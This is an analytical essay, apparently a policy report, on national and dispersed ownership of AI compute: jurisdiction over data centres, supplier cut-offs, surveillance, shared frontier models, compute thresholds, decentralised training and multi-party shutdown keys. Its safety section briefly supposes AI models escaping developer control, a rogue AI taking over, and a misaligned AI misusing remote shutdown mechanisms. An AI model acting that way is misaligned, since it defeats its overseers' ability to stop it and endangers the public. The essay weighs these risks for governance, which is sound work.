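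China's share is higher when measured in electricity because Chinese chips need more of it to do the same work, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would raise that figure to about 8%. Epoch AI notes that "China" in this count means companies based there, not the Chinese state.

Counting cloud regions, the groups of linked data centres that cloud companies offer to customers, can be especially misleading. In October 2023 China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, according to *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the best chip, were American. Counting data centres is no better. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford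 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but that total counts a small data centre that stores company payrolls the same as a huge AI data centre such as Colossus 2.

Europe 2031 also estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. It expects all European AI data centres together to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 alone can draw almost half of that.

### What governments have actually built

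Most of the compute in these national shares belongs to companies. Between 2019 and 2025, industry's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% to 80%, and the public sector's fell below 20%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. If those rates continued for five years, the ratio of company to public performance would grow nearly sixfold.

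JUPITER, in Germany, is one of the largest public machines and is running with 24,000 AI chips. The European Union's supercomputing body owns it jointly with German partners, the Jülich research centre operates it, and Nvidia supplied the chips. If each chip counts as one H100, JUPITER has nearly five times the compute that NAIRR had in 2025, but only about 0.1% of the compute the industry had sold worldwide by the end of that year.

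The EU's next step is much bigger. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories" to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If they open on time with 100,000 chips each, and each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, together they would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s. That is 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be less than 1% of the stock at the end of 2027.

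Other governments leave more to companies. India's AI Mission subsidises time on chips that private cloud firms own, and Japan has subsidised purchases by domestic cloud companies. In Britain, the University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a machine with about 5,400 Nvidia chips that is part of the country's AI Research Resource. In 2025, the partners in Stargate UAE, a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the Emirati company G42 would build the centre and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

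The largest figures in this field are for announced projects, not running machines. Europe 2031 lists projects announced by companies and governments totalling 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and warns that some may not go ahead. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States had run into serious trouble, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers. The figure was 30% in Malaysia, 18% in Japan and 10% in India. Gulf projects face an extra risk from the war in Iran, which Epoch AI warned in April 2026 could disrupt the region's investment in AI.

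### Whose law reaches a data centre

A government can claim authority over a data centre because it stands on that government's territory, or because a company from its country runs it. Several governments may therefore have power over the same building:

| Layer | Government with most power over it | What that government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The host country's | Send the police, cut the electricity, or order the operator to keep serving customers |
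| Owner | The one where the owner is based | Order the owner to sell the machines or stop renting them out |
| Operator | The one where the operator is based | Demand customers' data or order the operator to drop a customer |
| Chip designer | Usually the American one | Block replacements |

Hawkins and colleagues classify countries by where their compute is located, who owns it and who supplies the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of the 225 cloud regions run by nine large companies from the United States, China and Europe. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries. South Africa was the only country in Africa with any, and Brazil the only one in South America. The count leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so it probably understates what some countries have. If sovereign compute must be on a country's own soil and provided by a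 domestic company, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. If the chips must be domestic too, almost no country but the United States qualifies, since even China still relies on many foreign chips.

Most governments can more easily get a data centre built at home than find a domestic company to run it. Weighted by investment, American companies operate 48% of the data centres in Richardson and colleagues' dataset, and 56% of those intended for AI. Companies from the host country operate only 11% of the total, although the researchers could not identify the operator of another 36%. Every AI project with available chip information used American-designed chips.

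American law may therefore reach much further than American soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* starts from an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States and adds the American-operated part of the rest:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

For AI data centres, the same calculation, using 56%, gives about 80%. If American companies operate three-quarters of the projects with no known operator, as they do of those with a known one, the 76% rises to about 89%. These figures are rough because they use investment as a stand-in for computing power, include planned projects, and stop in the third quarter of 2024. Chinese projects are probably also undercounted, which would make these figures too high.

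A country can also have a legal claim over compute without controlling it. If Washington ordered an American company to shut off a customer in Paris and a French court ordered it to continue, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the government that could hurt it more. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the host country is better placed to enforce its rules, because other states often contest laws that reach abroad. But an operator can usually switch off a customer remotely before the host country's authorities can intervene.

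Cloud companies now sell governments products meant to deal with this problem. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls these products "sovereignty as a service". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give countries more control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of their dependence. If a ministry moves its data from Virginia to a Microsoft data centre in its own capital, a local court has power over the building, but Microsoft still runs the machines. Some governments seem willing to accept that. Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's cloud, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*.

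### When a foreign supplier stops the service

In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which has about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Neither American nor Indian law required this, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Nayara's staff lost access to their email and company data, and the company turned to an Indian firm, Rediff, for communications, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

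Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on a Monday, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing.

Neither Nayara nor Microsoft is based in the EU, but Microsoft does a great deal of business there, which was probably reason enough for it to be cautious. India had influence over Microsoft for the same reason, and a small country whose market mattered less to Microsoft might have waited longer. Nayara also had worse problems than its email. It had to cut back refining because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of storage, and Indian servers wouldn't have helped with either.

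A more recent case involved AI itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards against using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor, called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

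A country with its own data centres would have lost Fable 5 as well, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. It could have switched to an open-weight model that was a few months behind, if it had spare machines to run one. Suppose a country buys 90% of its AI services from abroad and runs the other 10% itself. If foreign suppliers cut it off, it can use its own machines for hospitals, the electricity grid and emergency services, and let less urgent work wait. That would be unpleasant, but the government would have time to negotiate, and the threat of a cut-off would be less frightening.

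This is the best argument for a national programme of modest size. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* likewise argues that middle-sized countries need only enough shared compute to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it change supplier. For Nayara, backing up its data on another company's servers would have been cheaper than a national data centre and solved much of the same problem.

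### Protection from foreigners and power over citizens

In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic could refuse to help the Pentagon with mass surveillance because the Pentagon needed its permission to use the model that way. A government with its own chips and an open-weight model wouldn't need anyone's permission. This would protect it from a foreign company's refusal, but it would also mean that no company could refuse to help with uses its citizens might want blocked.

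Watching citizens takes much less compute than competing with the leading AI companies. Suppose a government wants a model to read every message that 50 million people send. If each person sends 50 messages a day of about 100 tokens each, that comes to 250 billion tokens a day. In Epoch's example, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 would in practice process about 3.6 million tokens a second, counting both input and output, so it could process a day's messages in about 19 hours. The government would need more racks to cover phone calls and video, or to have the model reason at length about each message. But JUPITER has over 300 times as many chips, though older ones.

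A modest national programme would give a government far more compute than it needs to read its citizens' messages, but far too little to match a frontier developer. Cancelling the programme wouldn't prevent surveillance, because the government could still buy the few racks of servers it needed. Large programmes add more danger, because they could let a government replace with AI many of the officials who might refuse an illegal order.

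In discussing sovereignty, Hawkins and colleagues contrast autocratic arguments for state control of the internet with other countries' wish to be free of foreign interference. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one old meaning of sovereignty as the power to regulate what crosses a border, including information. A government can use that power to keep foreign companies away from its citizens' data, or to control what its citizens read.

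A country that wants protection from foreigners without giving its government more power over citizens could have the government pay for the machines but let somebody else run them. A law might assign them to a group of universities, set aside 10% of the hours for emergencies, and bar the police and intelligence services from using them without a court order. The operator could publish which public bodies used the machines, with which models and for how long. These limits would probably work well while courts and newspapers were free, but they would be much weaker against a government that had the parliamentary majority to change the law and could send police to the building.

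Emergencies are the hardest part to design for. If the country is cut off from foreign compute, it needs to switch its own machines to essential services within hours, but a ruler could invent or exaggerate an emergency to take over the machines. So the law could list in advance which services get the machines, leave the security services off the list, and make the emergency powers lapse after 30 days unless parliament renews them by a two-thirds vote.

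A government can watch its citizens with a few racks of servers bought elsewhere, so rules on its use of AI should apply to any machine. Requiring a court order to read people's messages, for example, protects them whichever computers the government uses. Restrictions on the national supercomputer alone would not prevent surveillance on other machines.

A country could also keep some of its machines abroad. If France and Germany each hosted half of the other's public compute, a French government that turned on its citizens would directly control only half of its own machines, and German operators could refuse to run the rest for it. But Germany could also cut off a French government that had done nothing wrong, for example during a trade dispute.

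### Whether middle-sized countries could share

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to develop frontier models together. They call these countries "bridge powers" because they have researchers, data and computing capacity, but not enough to keep up alone. The paper argues that without their own models, these countries must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind by limiting their use of it.

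The economic argument for sharing a model is sound. If ten countries split the cost of training one model equally, each pays a tenth of what it would pay to train the model alone, and each can then pay to run it for its own users.

Abecassis and colleagues' estimate of the cost is less convincing. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They note that these aren't annual budgets and that other forecasts are much higher. Final training runs account for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax. If the partnership did one $6.6 billion run a year and its share fell within that range, it would spend $29 billion to $69 billion a year on R&D compute, excluding the cost of serving users. The EU commitments that Abecassis and colleagues count towards the plan total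 a little over €20 billion. Rich countries could together afford the larger sum, but they would have to be much more committed to the plan than they seem now.

Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership can spend less than the leaders by finding better methods, as DeepSeek did. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes anyone born in Canada or France who now works in California, so it counts researchers the partnership might try to attract rather than those it already has.

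The alternative is to use open-weight models, which cost almost nothing to obtain. Abecassis and colleagues object that governments may stop the publication of these models once they become dangerous enough. This is a good reason to be able to train models, but not necessarily to compete at the frontier every year. A smaller partnership could keep a team and enough machines to improve the last good open model if publication stopped.

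Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership would still buy American chips. Its members would gain control of the location, owner and operator layers in the table, but the chip designer would stay the same.

One proposal for an international partnership calls for a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, to bring enough talented people together. According to the proposal, the partnership could spread its chips more widely, though concentrating them would still bring a marginal advantage in performance. The more chips a country hosts, the more power it has over the other members. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the chips and one left, a 100-day training run would take 125 days. If one country hosted 60% and left, the run would take 250 days. The partnership would also have to agree on sites and budgets quickly. ITER, the international fusion project that the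 proposal cites as a precedent, is many years late. A two-year delay would matter more for the partnership, because if the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, a fixed set of chips would shrink as a share of the total by a factor of nearly seven.

The hardest question is who gets the finished model. Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founding members, and list licensing, central operation and open release among the options. Each has different consequences for foreign dependence and for citizens:

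| Arrangement | If the members fall out | If one member's government turns on its citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Each government gets a copy of the weights | Every member keeps the last model | The others can't stop it from using the model |
| A central body runs the model for everyone | A member can lose access | The others can refuse to serve it |
| The partnership publishes the weights | Everyone keeps the last model | The others can't stop it, but its citizens can run the model too |

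Central operation gives citizens the most protection from their own governments, but only if the other members will act against those governments. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' different interests to make it harder for the partnership to withhold the model from anyone. That is reassuring for a country that fears its partners. But if all the other members had to agree before cutting one off, an abusive government could avoid this with the support of a single ally. The European Union, for example, can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously breached the Union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other.

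A partnership could require a vote of, say, three-quarters of the other members to cut off a member's access to the shared model, so that one ally couldn't block the decision. Those members would have to state a specific abuse that an independent court could check. Members would then risk losing the model in a dispute, but they could keep enough of their own compute to run an open model in the meantime.

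## What dispersal costs in safety

A partnership can cut off an abusive member only if it knows what that member is doing and can stop it. People who fear an AI catastrophe want somebody to be able to monitor and stop every developer of the most capable models in the same way. They worry that a model could help terrorists make a pandemic virus or escape its developer's control, so they prefer to keep such models in a few large data centres that officials can watch. Spreading compute among many owners hinders these officials for much the same reasons that it hinders a tyrant.

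### The case for a few watched sites

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published or stolen. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one copy runs on relatively little compute, so officials would struggle to find every copy. Dangerous outputs, such as the design of a new pathogen, can also be shared with people who don't have the model. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules about how people use models won't be enough, and that regulators also need to reach developers during training, when a model still occupies thousands of chips.

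The same reasoning applies in an emergency. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down dangerous systems is fairly simple while they are confined to data centres, but tracking down one that has spread could be "effectively impossible". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would use control over chips, clusters and supply chains to stop training runs above an agreed size.

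The risk of a catastrophe also grows with the number of developers. Suppose each company that trains frontier models has a 2% chance a year of causing one. The chance that at least one company does so in a given year is about 10% with five companies and about 64% with fifty. Someone who agrees with every complaint about the power of large AI companies can still oppose having fifty of them because of this risk.

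Dispersed ownership would put more machines beyond the reach of anyone trying to stop a dangerous model from running. It wouldn't necessarily create fifty frontier developers, because most small owners would run somebody else's model or rent out their chips.

Even when AI is kept in a few places, an off switch may not work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the switch helps only if people notice the danger in time, know which machines to stop, and can stop them without causing something worse. If a hospital depends on a system, or other organisations have already acted on its output, shutting down the original machine may not undo the damage.

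### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits oversight better than the other things that go into AI, because it has four useful properties.

Large amounts of AI compute are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, permits and a power supply. But officials can't tell from the building what the chips are doing, so they would still need reports from whoever runs the cluster.

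Compute is also excludable: whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because people can copy them almost for free once they are public.

The third property is that officials can measure compute. If they know that a company has 10,000 H100s, they can calculate that running the chips for 90 days at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed could put about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a model. It is much harder to estimate what 50 talented researchers could do in that time.

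Finally, a few suppliers make nearly all the chips, so a government can control sales without visiting every buyer.

Spreading out ownership affects these properties very differently depending on whether the machines move:

| Property | Many owners, a few large buildings | Many owners, machines in homes and small offices |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Unchanged | Much weaker |
| Excludability | The host can still cut off any machine | Officials have to persuade or force each owner |
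| Measurability | The host can count the chips | The total depends on what owners report |
| Concentrated supply | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Spreading legal ownership of compute therefore reduces safety only a little, while spreading physical custody reduces it a lot. Unfortunately, spreading custody also protects owners from a ruler better than spreading legal ownership does, because the police can easily enter a building that a safety regulator can easily inspect.

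The factor in the last row of the table limits the danger. A government that couldn't find every machine could still stop the sale of new chips and wait for the old ones to become outdated. A mistaken decision to disperse chips could therefore be partly reversed, though the old chips could still run any dangerous models their owners already had.

### Why thresholds assume large sites

Regulators don't want to inspect every computer, so they set thresholds and apply extra rules above a certain amount of compute. Some thresholds apply to individual models. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, and requires its developer to notify the authorities.

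Other thresholds apply to hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 50,000 H100 chips running at 8-bit precision. The rule covered only machines linked by fast connections within a single data centre. This made sense when every frontier model was trained in such a data centre, and it spared nearly everyone else from reporting.

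A much lower threshold would affect dispersed owners directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes putting every set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The cooperative's server, with eight H100s, would be exempt. But eight of Nvidia's B200s, the minimum for each participant in Covenant-72B's training, are equivalent to about 18 H100s. Their owners would have to give up custody of the chips, though they might keep legal ownership.

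Any fixed limit also becomes outdated, and it can end up either too strict or too loose. At the earlier estimate of $12,000 per H100-equivalent, a machine just over the agreement's limit costs about $204,000. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective every year, the same machine will cost about $15,000 in ten years, and a rule written for small data centres will apply to people whose machines cost as much as a modest car.

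Raising the limit would avoid that, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time, as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. A limit that stops a dangerous model today could therefore let an equally dangerous one through in a few years.

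Thresholds in dollars have the same problem. California's SB-1047, which never became law, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin notes in *d/acc* (2025) that DeepSeek soon trained a leading model, V3, for a reported $6 million. He adds that spending was moving from training to inference, which a threshold on training costs doesn't cover. Regulators could keep revising the threshold, but they would then be deciding how many people may own compute without supervision.

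### When a training run has no single owner

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two developments that people often confuse. It uses "distributed training" for one company coordinating several data centres, and "decentralised training" for many people contributing machines with no central organisation coordinating the work.

Distributed training is a smaller problem for regulators than dispersed ownership. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, however many sites they use. A regulator can watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud firms already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Officials who want to stop a training run can call the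 company. Heim and Pilz's argument depends on concentrated ownership, so it would weaken if plans to spread ownership succeeded on a large scale. The article adds that reinforcement learning may make oversight harder because it needs less communication between sites.

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could deprive regulators of what they call "shutdownability", the option of stopping a system that is out of control or in the wrong hands. Open-weight models weaken this option less, they argue, because anyone who wants to run one at scale still needs specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters. A decentralised network might both train and run models, leaving regulators no obvious place to intervene. Thresholds would also be less effective, since a rule addressed to a single developer or cloud company may miss work that many parties share.

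No network had reached that point when they wrote, and in 2026 a government could have stopped Pluralis's run with one order. Advocates of dispersal want to remove that vulnerability, which a safety regulator would see as the last remaining safeguard.

The stakes are low so far, because Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented decentralised run, used only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in such runs grows 20-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for past runs, one will cross the threshold in spring 2027. At the fivefold rate that the latest runs suggest, one will cross it in early 2028. Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced at big data centres can control only models too large for these networks to train. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak could pass the EU's threshold in less than two months.

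That would still be far below the frontier. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. It adds very little at present, because anyone can download open-weight models far better than Covenant-72B. The marginal risk would rise if companies stopped publishing weights because their models had become too dangerous. Decentralised training would then be most useful as insurance and most worrying to regulators, because it could give people capabilities that companies were withholding.

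Kryś and colleagues don't think these methods make compute less important. The largest companies can adopt any method that helps small networks, and they have far more chips to run it on. Export controls would still affect who can train the best models.

### Strengthening defences instead

Drago and Laine would rather prevent catastrophes with better defences than with central control. They want several layers of imperfect defences, including DNA screening, sewage monitoring, ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems, and AI that rewrites old software to make it more secure.

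In the earlier example, such defences would have to stop nine out of ten disasters to bring the total risk from fifty developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, down to about the level of five. That may be possible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It looks harder for pandemics, because putting lamps into millions of buildings takes years. The argument also depends on the defences being in place before the danger arrives. If a government dispersed chips before installing the lamps, the years in between would be very risky.

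Drago and Laine also argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which many other people had capable AI. They acknowledge that this depends on how quickly the rogue system could improve itself. If it could quickly become vastly more powerful, the priority would be to stop anyone from creating it, which favours having few developers. They think slower improvement is more likely. Zuckerberg's guess that self-improvement could bring a 100-fold gain suggests otherwise.

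Buterin also wants to combine decentralisation with better defences. He thinks decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. Where attack is easier, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or a protector who stays in charge permanently. If he is right, dispersal is safe only with good defences, and a country that can't build them will probably not keep ownership dispersed either.

### The danger of the watcher

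The strongest objection to concentrating compute at a few sites is that the supervisor may be more dangerous than the people it supervises. In the example, going from fifty developers to one cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 64% to 2%, but a ruler who wants control of AI then needs to capture only one body.

Sastry and colleagues make the case for governing compute, but they take seriously the risk that it could concentrate power. They describe a joint international AI project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and write that in the worst case it could make an oppressive or illegitimate government more likely to monopolise the technology. They also describe a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most of the best new chips and release them at a pace they consider safe. They admit that this could give too much power to the member states or to the officials running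 the reserve.

Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that governments would normally exempt their own forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. A regime that inspected every cooperative but no military data centre would increase the government's advantage over its citizens without reducing this danger.

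This argument is strong against a single project but weaker against inspecting a dozen companies, because an inspector who can only look at records has much less power than a director who decides what everyone's chips will do. On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists as one of the main objections to working against concentrated power that it could reduce other risks from AI.

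### Chips that many people own and somebody counts

A register could let officials keep track of AI chips even if many people owned them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to both know where all the AI chips are, so that neither has to trust the other to keep an agreement. Several critics called this a "global panopticon". That seems too strong, because a list of locations doesn't reveal what anyone asks a model. But a future ruler could use the list to find everyone who holds chips.

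Exempting small owners would protect them from this, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of any controls. But small holdings add up. If citizens owned a tenth of the compute sold by the end of 2025, it would amount to 250,000 servers like the cooperative's. No single server would look important, but together they would have more compute than OpenAI used then.

A better rule might register networks instead of machines. Whoever organised a network above a certain size would have to report its total capacity and what it was training, while the owners' names and addresses stayed private. But a network with no organiser would have nobody to file the report, and the government would have to either tolerate it or search for its members.

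Publicly registering large owners would help show who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much compute. *New 80k problem profile* suggests that this knowledge could help against several kinds of power concentration at once. It would also help against accidents and give chip owners the kind of warning that let Bitcoin's miners leave GHash. A register that published details of the largest users and left small owners anonymous would focus scrutiny on the powerful.

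### Shutdown keys held by several bodies

Buterin describes a way for the world to slow AI down without giving one government control over the process. Large-scale AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies would have to authorise all of them or none. Consumer hardware would be exempt. He would consider this if liability law weren't enough, and wants it to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

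The all-or-nothing rule protects small owners well, because the three bodies couldn't switch off one dissident cooperative without also switching off Google. But the rule also means they couldn't stop one government's surveillance system without stopping everyone else's industrial chips. The design therefore guards against a catastrophe that threatens everybody but does almost nothing to prevent ordinary tyranny.

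The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose that each body has a 5% chance of wrongly withholding its signature over some period, and a 70% chance of rightly withholding it in a real emergency, and that they decide independently:

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance of a mistaken shutdown | Chance of shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 97% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 78% |
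| Any one | 0.01% | 34% |

Buterin's rule, in the first row, is the most reliable in an emergency, but it lets any one body stop the world's large AI systems. That body could demand a trade deal in return for next week's signature. Requiring only two signatures prevents such blackmail but leaves the systems running in more emergencies. If two of the three bodies answer to the same government, that government could still stop the systems by itself.

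Sastry and colleagues discuss a related idea, requiring several parties to approve each very large training run. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They think it could spread power by preventing anyone from acting alone, or concentrate it among those with a veto. The parties would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, which could mean seeing a company's secrets.

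The keys create a new danger. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed all the keys that authorise them. It recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. Each backup must also be guarded. Sastry and colleagues add that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers that people depend on.

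According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), arrangements that require several independent jurisdictions to agree before chips are disabled exist only as concepts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls for such agreement before anyone slows chips remotely or revokes their licences, because governments could otherwise use these powers against competitors or legitimate research. It reports the concern that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off switch. It also cautions against copying the international system for inspecting nuclear material, since people can copy software and AI changes much faster.

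The key-holder can become a new centre of power, but how dangerous it is depends on what the key lets it do. A body that can only stop all chips at once can blackmail the world, though using the power also hurts its own members. A body that can stop selected chips can punish its enemies with little harm to its own members, so this power is more tempting to abuse. Neither kind of key lets its holder run the chips for its own purposes, so both are less dangerous than a single project that owns everything.

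### What would change the balance

A decentralised training run that passed 10²⁵ FLOP and produced a model close to the best open-weight ones would strengthen the case for keeping chips in a few monitored sites, particularly if the organisers couldn't stop the run themselves. If no network had come near that by the end of 2028, regulators would have less reason to worry about small owners. Evidence that AI systems could improve themselves very quickly would favour having few developers.

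Drago and Laine's approach would look much safer if open-weight models became good at hacking but defenders used the same models to repair their software first, so that serious attacks didn't increase. A government that used a chip register to harass critics would confirm the fears of people who want unregistered machines, while ten years of restraint would weaken those fears, at least in that country.

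Governments could test shared shutdown keys at a modest cost. They could fit a three-key lock to one public machine, such as JUPITER, give the keys to bodies in three countries, and hold unannounced drills with simulated emergencies, only some of which justify a shutdown. If the key-holders often stopped the machine without good reason, or couldn't agree in time when a shutdown was justified, it would be reckless to give them shutdown keys for the world's compute.
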